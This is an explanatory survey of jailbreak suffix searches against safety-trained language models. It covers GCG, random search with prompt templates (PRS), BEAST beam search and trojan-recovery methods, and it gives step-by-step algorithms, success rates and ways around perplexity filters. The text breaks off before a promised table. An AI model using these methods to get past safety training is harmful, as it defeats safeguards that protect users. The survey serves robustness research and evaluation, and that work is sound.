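# Random search and beam search as alternatives to gradients for finding jailbreak suffixes

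## Jailbreak suffixes and how gradient-guided search finds them

A jailbreak suffix is text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a safety-trained language model answer it instead of refusing. Most suffixes look like gibberish because a computer search writes them. The search tries many strings, measures how close each one brings the model to complying, and keeps the best. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses derivatives computed inside the model to decide which strings to try. Random search and beam search use only the model's output probabilities. Computing the derivatives requires the model's weights, whereas some commercial services have returned probabilities to any paying customer.

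### Tokens, refusals and the suffix

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

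Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to such a request by submitting a modified version of it. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as elaborate role play. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the suffix attack famous. This attack leaves the request unchanged and adds optimized tokens after it.

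The attacker controls only part of what the model reads. A chat application puts its own instructions before the user's message and a marker after it to open the model's turn, so the suffix is never the last thing before the reply. This makes the search harder, because the suffix has to influence the reply despite tokens in between that the attacker cannot change.

### What the search minimizes

A search needs a number to improve. For suffix attacks that number is usually the token-forcing loss. The attacker picks a target string, the opening words that the model should produce, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Write $x$ for everything the model reads, suffix included, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the target string. The loss is

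$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

A lower loss is better for the attacker, and a loss near zero means the model is almost certain to begin its response with the target. If the model gives each of four target tokens a probability of one half, the whole string has probability 1/16 and the loss is about 2.8 (using natural logarithms). Because the attacker already knows the target tokens, a single forward pass yields every term of the sum. Evaluating the loss therefore requires only the model's probabilities. The attacker uses derivatives only to work out how to lower it.

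Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of a response instead of the full harmful answer. A full answer written in advance is only one of many that would serve, and the model may be unlikely to give it. It also fits a single request, whereas they wanted suffixes that work on many. They decided against targeting only the first token, "Sure", because a suffix could make it likely by changing the subject and asking for a joke. So the target also repeats the request.

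The plan works only if a model that has opened affirmatively goes on to comply. Wei and colleagues explain that it tends to do so because a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic opening in the text from which models first learn, so the model is far more likely to continue than to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their original versions on harmful answers and found that their token probabilities differ mostly over the first few tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers forced the original Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful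 answer to the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

That is good evidence for the models of 2023 and 2024, but it reflects how they were trained and need not hold for models trained differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard preference-training method. The effect persists well past the opening of the response, and the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Against a model trained this way, a suffix could reach a very low token-forcing loss and still not produce a jailbreak.

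### Three levels of access

What an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with a downloaded open model. With logprob access, the attacker sends text and receives log-probabilities for output tokens, which are enough to score a suffix but not to differentiate the score. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the generated reply. Researchers often use "black-box" for both of the weaker levels, but the difference between them matters a good deal for random search and beam search.

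An attacker without white-box access to a model can still attempt a transfer attack, which means optimizing a suffix on a different model and trying it on the target. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. At least one of several suffixes worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The researchers suspected that the GPT-3.5 rate was high partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

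### Counting successes

Percentages like these are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. The definition is simple enough. If $r_i$ is the model's response to the attacked version of request $y_i$, then over $N$ requests

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(r_i, y_i),$$

where the judge $c$ returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. All the difficulty sits in $c$. Most researchers count a sincere attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong. Under the rules of Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of attacks and defenses, malicious code with bugs in it still counts, because the aim is to measure the model's safeguards and not its skill.

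The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. If the response contains "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or the like, the attack failed; otherwise it succeeded. This rule wrongly counts off-topic rambling as a success and a response that apologizes before complying as a failure. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared judges with human labels on 300 prompts and responses, and the rule matched the human labels only 56.0% of the time. On the 100 pairs in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), agreement was around 80%, but the rule still labeled 23% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks. The gap in agreement probably reflects the mix of responses in the two sets, so a judge's accuracy on one set may not hold on another.

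Another kind of judge is a classifier trained for the task. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to decide whether a response exhibits the requested behavior. It agreed with humans 78.3% of the time in *JailbreakBench*, and 82% and 90% of the time in two settings of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), where it was the best of the judges compared. The third kind is a general language model that reads the request and the response and gives a verdict or a score, where a score above some threshold counts as success. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, GPT-4 matched the majority of three expert annotators 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. In *GuidedBench* (2025), three language models agreed with two human experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 responses, about as well as the experts agreed with each other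 (93.4%).

The better judges are decent but not interchangeable. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that two judges differed by about 30% in ASR on the same models. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing the limit on how many tokens a model can generate can shift ASR by up to 30% when it is measured by phrase matching. They also counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. A modest gap in ASR between two attacks therefore means little unless the same judge scored both under the same settings.

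### From HotFlip to ARCA

Text is awkward to optimize because tokens are discrete. An attacker can nudge a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no slight nudge from one word to the next. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use derivatives anyway. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, and differentiated the loss with respect to those entries as though they could vary continuously. If $g$ is the gradient at one position, swapping character $a$ for character $b$ should change the loss by roughly

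$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_b - g_a.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient) thus estimate the effect of every possible swap at once, whereas testing the swaps directly would take one model run each. HotFlip did far more damage to news classifiers than random character changes, a gradient-free baseline, though the comparison used a small classifier and a short alphabet.

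*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to whole vocabularies and to strings that work on any input. Three nonsense words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search used the gradient estimate to select the most promising tokens at each position, then ranked them by their actual loss. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to find out what models know rather than to attack them, simplified this to two stages. The method picks one position and uses the gradient to shortlist the top $k$ replacements, then runs $k$ forward passes and keeps the best one.

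By early 2023 the most refined of these methods was ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023). It averages gradients taken at several candidate tokens, so that the estimate depends less on the token currently in the position. Like earlier methods, ARCA uses gradients to save compute, since exact scoring takes one forward pass for each token in the vocabulary.

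Early gradient-guided attacks rarely worked on chat models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gave ARCA and another gradient method, GBDA, up to 30 tokens with which to make models produce toxic phrases. On Vicuna, an open chatbot, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. To tell whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases that were guaranteed to have solutions. They ran many short token sequences through GPT-2, a small older model, noted rare outputs that some sequence had triggered, and tested whether the attacks could trigger the same outputs. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%.

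Carlini and colleagues concluded that existing text attacks were too weak to test aligned models, and conjectured that a stronger one would succeed. They measured the attacks against brute-force enumeration, which used no gradients. Brute force scored 100% by construction, because the researchers kept only cases it had already solved, so the score is not evidence that searching without gradients works better.

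### One step of GCG

The stronger attack, GCG, came a month later. It starts from a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats the step below. In their experiments, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, $k = 256$, $B = 512$, and 500 steps.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. This gives the token gradient at all 20 suffix positions, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary.
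2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries, the ones that should lower the loss most. (The $g_a$ term is the same for every replacement at a position, so it does not affect the ranking.)
3. Build $B$ candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix, picks a position at random and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate and compute its true token-forcing loss.
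5. Make the candidate with the lowest true loss the new suffix.

The algorithm uses the gradient only in steps 1 and 2, to propose candidates. In step 3, the top token on a shortlist and the 256th have the same chance of selection, and step 5 chooses the winner entirely by exact evaluation. The published algorithm does not compare the winner with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

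With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The shortlists cut these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, or 0.8%, and GCG evaluates at most 512 of those per step. A full run of 500 steps therefore takes at most 256,000 evaluations, about 40% of what a single exhaustive step would take. GCG is still slow. Mazeika and colleagues put it at 20 minutes per request for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. Forward passes take up nearly all of that time, and computing the gradient takes very little.

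To make one suffix work on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over 25 requests, adding each request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a method that adjusts continuous token representations, then rounds them to real tokens. The table gives ASR in percent, with Vicuna-7B before the slash and Llama-2-7B-Chat after it.

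| Method | Exact harmful string | One suffix per request | One suffix for 25 requests, tried on 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| PEZ | 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 / 3 | 95 / 45 | 98 / 35 |
| GCG | 88 / 57 | 99 / 56 | 98 / 84 |

Carlini and colleagues' conjecture had held up, and the field took GCG as its starting point. Gray Swan, an AI security company, describes GCG in its retrospective on the work, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, as the first automated attack able to get around the safeguards of aligned models. Follow-up work tended to improve the gradient. For example, *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) averaged it over successive steps. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) still used GCG as the representative attack on tokens. Because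 GCG had worked after years of failed attempts with other methods, it was natural to think that the gradient was the reason.

The table does not support that inference very well, because all four methods in it use gradients. The closest comparison is between GCG and AutoPrompt. Both rank replacements by gradient and check them with forward passes, but AutoPrompt's candidates all share one position per step, while GCG's are spread over all 20. That change alone raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 on new requests from 35% to 84%. GBDA and PEZ, which follow the gradient through a continuous space instead of testing individual swaps, hardly worked at all. Zou and colleagues called the gradients "highly noisy" and remarked that greedy exhaustive search, which uses no gradient, typically performs well but requires too much computation. The comparison lacked a less computationally demanding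 search without gradients, and later searches of that kind did rival GCG.

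## Demonstrations of random search with a prompt template

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, reported a 100% ASR on Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and several other open models without computing gradients. Their attack, PRS, puts the harmful request inside a handwritten prompt template and uses random search to find a suffix. GCG's published rate on the smallest Llama 2 chat model was 54%. This gap can't be attributed to the search method alone, because PRS also differs from GCG in its template and choice of starting suffix.

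### One iteration of the search

PRS starts with a suffix of 25 tokens and repeats three steps.

1. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few contiguous tokens there with random ones.
2. Run the model forward and read the log-probability of the first target token, usually "Sure", at the start of the response.
3. Keep the change if that log-probability rose. Otherwise go back to the previous suffix.

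The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations and can restart up to 10 times, though one run was usually enough. The four proposals below use invented numbers, starting from a suffix that gives "Sure" a log-probability of −6.0, or a probability of about 0.25%.

| Proposal | Tokens replaced | Current logprob | Logprob after the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–10 | −6.0 | −6.4 | Reject |
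| 2 | 17–18 | −6.0 | −5.1 | Keep |
| 3 | 3–5 | −5.1 | −5.3 | Reject |
| 4 | 9–11 | −5.1 | −3.9 | Keep |

Proposal 3 improves on the original suffix, but the search rejects it because it doesn't improve on the suffix from proposal 2. After four evaluations, the probability of "Sure" is about 2%, roughly eight times its starting value.

GCG moves to the best of 512 candidates, while PRS evaluates one candidate at a time and never accepts a worse suffix. PRS also has no shortlist of promising replacements. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about a billion ways to replace two adjacent tokens, so 10,000 iterations sample a tiny fraction of the possible changes. The search can succeed only if helpful changes are common enough to find by chance.

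PRS can target "Sure" alone because the template handles the rest of the response. Zou and colleagues had decided against this target. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried other affirmative words and saw no improvement.

The three researchers trace random search to a 1963 paper by Leonard Rastrigin on controlling systems with many parameters. A closer ancestor is an attack on image classifiers that all three had worked on. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) altered square patches at random positions in an image, using only the classifier's output scores. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, it was at least 1.8 times as query-efficient as the best recent method of its kind when any wrong label counted as success. It could also outperform white-box attacks that used gradients. It was immune to gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients are misleading although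 the classifier is still easy to fool. The researchers tried random search on language models partly because of this earlier work, and partly because the method is simple and running a model only forward takes less memory than computing gradients.

### What the template does

The template is fixed text around the request. It sets how the model should open its response and structure the rest, rules out the usual ways of refusing, presents the request as hypothetical and requires the model to stay on topic. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned these rules one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then adapted the template to some models, but never to individual requests. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) object that this ties the attack to a long text written for a specific model.

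A formula from Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, helps to separate the template's work from the suffix's. Let $A$ be the event that the response opens affirmatively and $B$ the event that it opens with a refusal. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\,P(\text{success} \mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{success} \mid B).$$

The second product is usually small because a response that opens with a refusal rarely turns into a harmful answer. Suffix search directly raises $P(A)$. A template can raise $P(A)$ too, but less reliably, and it can also raise $P(\text{success} \mid A)$, which the search does not optimize. If a search raises $P(A)$ to 90% but only 30% of the affirmative openings lead to a harmful answer, the attack works 27% of the time. If a template raises that 30% to 95%, the attack works about 86% of the time with the same search.

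The second factor does fall short in practice. Wang and colleagues describe models that say "Sure" and then refuse in the next sentence, give instructions for an unrelated task, or offer harmless advice framed as educational. Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar when they varied the suffix length on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 iterations per run. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest ASR of any length but not the lowest log-probability for "Sure". Very long suffixes often made the model answer some other request. They also ended with worse log-probabilities on average than 25-token suffixes, even though more tokens give the search more freedom. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization.

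### Self-transfer

Random search is sensitive to its starting point, so Andriushchenko and colleagues first ran it on an easier request and used the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder ones. They call this self-transfer because the suffix is reused across requests on the same model. The reused suffix often worked on the new request unchanged or after a little more searching. Suffixes also transferred to some extent from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, though repeating the procedure for each size worked best.

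On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations of random search took 20.9 minutes on one A100 processor, about as long as Mazeika and colleagues' estimate for a full GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model. With self-transfer, fewer than 10% of requests needed that many iterations, and most needed fewer than 200. These counts exclude the work of finding the first suffix, which is reasonable for an attacker with many requests but understates the work for an attacker with one.

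Self-transfer does not require random search. GCG could also start from a suffix found for another request, since Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred to new requests.

### Results on open models

The main experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The Llama models also had a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that told them to be safe, which makes them harder to attack. The table gives ASR in percent. A dash means Andriushchenko and colleagues report no figure.

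| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer | GCG, from earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 | 54 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | – | 100 | 30 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 | – | 100 | 38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 70 | 100 | – | 70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90 | 100 | – | – |

Random search can make the attack succeed where the template alone fails. On Llama-3-8B, the template alone failed on all 50 requests, and adding the search made all 50 succeed. On Gemma-7B, the search raised the number of successes from 10 to 42. The search had little room to improve the results on some other models, because the template alone reached 98% on Vicuna-13B and 100% on Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4-340B.

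The Llama-2-7B row is the most useful for a comparison with GCG. With the template and random search, PRS succeeded on 25 of 50 requests, against the equivalent of 27 for GCG, a difference that could easily be chance. So random search with the template did about as well as published GCG without it. Adding self-transfer raised PRS from 50% to 100%, so the headline gap of 100% to 54% is weak evidence about the value of gradients.

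Separating the effect of the template from that of the search method would take two more experiments on the same model, random search without the template and GCG with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran neither for this comparison and took the GCG figures from other papers. For the 13-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 and for Mistral, those figures also come from a different set of requests and a different judge. Nurlanov and colleagues later tested random search without a template on Llama-2-7B and found that it came close to GCG at equal compute.

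The high scores hold up fairly well under other judges. Andriushchenko and colleagues regraded their strongest attacks on ten models. Llama-3-70B, like GPT-4, gave a 100% attack success rate for every model. Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases gave 90% to 98%, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, gave 86% to 98%. This check matters because, as Nurlanov and colleagues point out, PRS consults a judge during the attack to select prompts. An attack that keeps trying until a judge approves can exploit the judge's mistakes.

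The template makes one such mistake more likely because it prescribes what a compliant response should look like. Some responses from Claude 2.1 reproduced the template's outline without filling in any of the steps, and GPT-4 scored them 10 out of 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected all the responses by hand and found many false positives only on that model. They also tried a second template on Llama-2-7B with search and self-transfer. Its ASR was 76% when judged by GPT-4 but 16% when judged by the phrase list.

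### Rerunning PRS and GCG under one judge

Later work removed some of these mismatches. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* breaks down ASR on the JailbreakBench requests by where each request came from. On Llama 2, PRS worked on 100% of the requests from AdvBench, 93% of those from two other collections and 85% of the newly written ones. The rates for GCG were 6%, 4% and 2%. PRS may have done best on AdvBench because its designers had used that collection and fitted the template to it. Or the new requests may simply be harder, since the ASR of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting the request for another, also dropped on Vicuna, from 83% on AdvBench requests to 58% on the new ones.

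The broadest comparison is in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024), which tested both attacks on ten open models with the same 300 HarmBench requests, the same system prompt and the same judge, the HarmBench classifier. On average, PRS succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 28%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 97% and 10%. Two of the researchers also labeled 2,000 responses without knowing which attack had produced them. The classifier agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, so judging errors cannot account for a gap that wide.

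PRS had its lowest success rate, 46%, on Gemma-7B, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported 100%. They had used no system prompt for Gemma, whereas Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2's system prompt for every model. With that prompt, the search still made "Sure" likely fairly quickly, so $P(A)$ in Wang and colleagues' formula was high, but $P(\text{success} \mid A)$ was not, because the model often refused immediately after "Sure".

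Boreiko and colleagues also tested both attacks against a filter that blocks prompts containing very unusual pairs of adjacent tokens. The filter let through 99.9% of ordinary text and stopped nearly all standard PRS and GCG prompts. They then adapted each attack to accept only changes that pass the filter, and limited PRS's proposals to the 100,000 most common pairs. The adapted PRS had an average success rate of 82%, compared with 24% for the adapted GCG. PRS therefore does not seem to depend on the kind of gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

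These reruns show that PRS with its template beats plain GCG by a wide margin. They don't isolate the effect of the search, because PRS used its template in all of them and GCG had none.

### GCG inside a template

*TASO* comes closest to the missing experiment. Wang and colleagues started from a template adapted from PRS and searched for a suffix with nano-GCG, an improved implementation of GCG. If the attack failed, GPT-4 Turbo summarized how the target model had avoided answering, and the program added a rule to the template forbidding that behavior. The cycle then restarted with a fresh suffix, for up to 10 rounds. They tested 50 HarmBench requests and computed the final scores with the HarmBench classifier, so their results can be compared with those of Boreiko and colleagues for the models both teams attacked. The figures are ASR in percent.

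| Model | GCG without a template (Boreiko and colleagues) | Random search in a template (Boreiko and colleagues) | GCG in a template (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36 | 82 | 88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 97 | 86 |

Adding a template brings GCG from far behind random search to roughly level with it. On Llama-3-8B, the template raises GCG's success rate from 9% to 88%. This strongly suggests that most of PRS's lead over GCG in the earlier comparisons came from the template rather than the absence of gradients.

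The table does not show which search is better inside a template. Wang and colleagues rewrote the template as they went, used 50-token suffixes and a stronger version of GCG, and tested a sixth as many requests. In their main experiments, they used nano-GCG on open models and random search on GPT models, so they never ran both searches on the same model. A clean test would hold the template, the starting suffix and the number of evaluations fixed and change only how the attack proposes new tokens.

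### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

The template mattered even more on R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand GCG. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B while keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, they took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG and trained the model to refuse them. They refreshed a fifth of the pool every 50 steps so that training would keep including new suffixes. GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same tests.

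PRS did little better at first. The default template worked on 8% of requests alone and on 12% with random search and self-transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues then switched to a template that shows the model an example of a harmful request being answered and prompts it to continue the pattern. That template alone reached 90%, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. The search now targeted the word "Step" because the new template called for a different opening.

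Changing the template thus added 82 percentage points before any search. With the new template, the search added 10 points, or five requests, while search and self-transfer together added 4 points with the old one. Most of the improvement on R2D2 came from a person rewriting the prompt, although the model appears in the PRS results as one that random search broke after GCG had failed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular prompt structure, a request followed by a suffix. Tests in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) support this. GCG failed completely against R2D2, but PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests, and prompts filled with examples of compliance succeeded on 42.5%. R2D2's responses also depended on how politely a request was phrased. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me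 a story?" It complied with only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests written in HarmBench's commanding style.

The same paper contains the best result for a defense against PRS. The researchers trained models against small disturbances to token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. This takes far less compute than running GCG during training. Using the commands published by its designers, PRS succeeded on 100% of requests against the ordinary Phi-3-Mini and on none against three models with the new training.

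Those zeros are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The published commands use a template written for other models, and R2D2 also looked nearly safe until someone tried a different template. PAIR still succeeded on 40% of requests against one of the three models, a version of Phi-3-Mini, which suggests that a better template might have worked on that model too. PAIR failed on every request against the other version of Phi-3-Mini.

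### The 2024 trojan competition

The researchers who developed PRS also used random search to win a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning. The organizers had planted a trojan in each of five versions of Llama-2-7B, as they describe in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). A trojan is a secret string that makes a normally safe model answer harmful requests. The organizers planted each one by tampering with a quarter of the safety-training data, so that the model learned to comply whenever the string appeared.

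For each of the five models, entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made the model's answers as harmful as possible across a set of requests. A separate reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers, and the organizers added up the five models' average scores. Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The task resembles a search for a jailbreak suffix, except that everyone knew a good suffix existed.

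The winning search changed one random token at a time and kept the change if the average reward fell. With the full vocabulary this was hopelessly slow. Even a five-token suffix, the length that worked best, allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ combinations. So the team used the models' weights to discard most tokens in advance. They reasoned that tokens from a trojan appear unusually often in the tampered training data and that training should therefore have shifted their embeddings more than those of other tokens. For each pair of models $M_r$ and $M_s$, they listed the $k$ tokens whose embeddings differed most. The candidates for model $M_r$ were the tokens that appeared on its lists with all four other models:

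$$\mathrm{cand}(M_r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}k(M_r, M_s).$$

This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates, there are fewer than a billion possible five-token suffixes, over ten trillion times fewer than before. The random search used no gradients, but it could succeed only because the team built the candidate pool by comparing the weights of five sibling models, which an attacker with only logprob access could not have done.

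The winning entry also used gradients. Models 1 and 4 tended to refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the team computed the token gradient for making that refusal less likely. They then restricted the random search to the 1,024 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. GCG shortlists tokens in the same way but chooses among them differently.

Andriushchenko and colleagues say that gradient guidance made their entry "slightly better" for some models, though the scores suggest a somewhat larger effect. Their winning entry totaled −33.4, against −29.7 for the runner-up. An earlier version without gradients, which relied only on the narrowed pool, scored −30.2 against the runner-up's −29.2 on a slightly different set of test requests. Random search would therefore probably have won without gradients, but by a much smaller margin. Most of the gain from gradients came on model 4,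 where the score improved from −4.7 to −7.1. That beat the organizers' trojan, which scored −5.2, with a suffix that shared no tokens with it. The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines its best suffixes, and Rando and colleagues report that its largest improvements came from a GCG step.

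## Demonstrations of beam search over sampled tokens

PRS depends on a handwritten template and a starting suffix. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, a gradient-free search that needs neither. BEAST builds a suffix from left to right, sampling candidates for each next token from the model under attack and keeping several unfinished suffixes at once. With one minute per request on a single GPU, it reached an ASR of 89% on Vicuna-7B but only 9% on Llama-2-7B.

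### How BEAST builds a suffix

Beam search generates text by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam, instead of only one. BEAST has three settings: the beam size $k_1$, the number of tokens $k_2$ to try after each partial suffix, and the final suffix length $L$.

1. Give the model the request, leave the user's message open, and sample $k_1$ different tokens from its next-token probabilities. Each is now a one-token suffix in the beam.
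2. For every suffix in the beam, sample $k_2$ different next tokens in the same way and append each one. This gives $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates.
3. Close the user's message after each candidate and compute the perplexity of the target string.
4. Keep the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest perplexity as the new beam, and record the best candidate so far at any length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the suffixes have $L$ tokens, then return the best candidate on record.

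Perplexity is the token-forcing loss averaged over the $H$ target tokens and exponentiated:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(x)}{H}\right).$$

If each target token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Since $H$ is fixed for a given target, perplexity ranks candidates in the same order as the loss.

The example below uses $k_1 = k_2 = 2$ and invented numbers. After step 1, the beam contains the one-token suffixes "with" and "in".

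| Round | Suffix in the beam | Sampled token | Perplexity of the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with | a | 9.0 | Drop |
| 1 | with | examples | 6.5 | Keep |
| 1 | in | two | 5.2 | Keep |
| 1 | in | simple | 7.1 | Drop |
| 2 | with examples | and | 6.0 | Drop |
| 2 | with examples | from | 4.1 | Keep |
| 2 | in two | parts | 4.8 | Keep |
| 2 | in two | short | 5.5 | Drop |

After round 1, "in two" ranks first, so a search that kept only one suffix would have discarded "with examples". The beam keeps it, and one of its extensions ranks first in round 2. But step 4 doesn't require the survivors to have different parents, so extensions of one strong suffix can fill the whole beam.

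In their main experiments, Sadasivan and colleagues set $k_1 = k_2 = 15$ and $L = 40$. Each round scores 225 candidates, and a full run takes about 8,800 evaluations. *ADAPT* (2026), which uses the search to find inputs that activate particular features inside a model, notes that the forward pass that scores a candidate also yields the probabilities for sampling the next token, so sampling needs no separate pass.

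### How it differs from random search

BEAST never revises a token once it has been added, whereas PRS can return to any position in the suffix and try again. If the third token turns out to be a poor choice, BEAST can recover only if the beam still holds a suffix without it. BEAST also stops at 40 tokens, while random search can run for as long as the attacker chooses. The only ways to use more compute on BEAST are to widen the beam, lengthen the suffix or start a new run.

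The two methods also propose tokens differently. PRS draws them at random, while BEAST samples them from the model's predictions for the next token in the user's message. Both use the target string only to score candidates, whereas GCG also uses the gradient of the loss to choose which candidates to score.

Sadasivan and colleagues sample from the model to keep the suffix readable, not to lower the loss faster. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives the same reason. Readability didn't matter for its experiments on classifiers, so it drew the tokens from separate small models, one with 14 million parameters. Sadasivan and colleagues' published suffixes look like muddled instructions about length, format or audience, with stray words mixed in. A larger $k_2$ lets in less likely tokens and makes the text worse. The attacker can also let the model write several tokens freely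 for each one the search selects. With one to five tokens per round, ASR varied between 84% and 100% without a clear trend, while the time per request rose from 2.6 to 5.6 minutes.

BEAST samples candidate tokens from the target model, so it needs next-token probabilities in the middle of the user's message. A chat service normally closes the message before the model produces anything. An attacker with only logprob access would therefore have to sample from another model and use the service just for scoring. Sadasivan and colleagues ran the search only on open models and tested commercial ones with transfer attacks.

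### Results within one and two minutes

The main experiment used the first 100 AdvBench requests, seven open chat models and one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU, and allowed one or two minutes per request. The researchers generated five responses to each attacked request and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained no refusal phrase. This rule is generous, since 67% of requests would count as jailbroken if each response independently had a 20% chance of containing no refusal phrase.

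The table gives ASR in percent. AutoDAN here is the gradient-guided attack by Sicheng Zhu and colleagues (2023), which optimizes for readable text as well as for the target string. (Another attack has the same name.)

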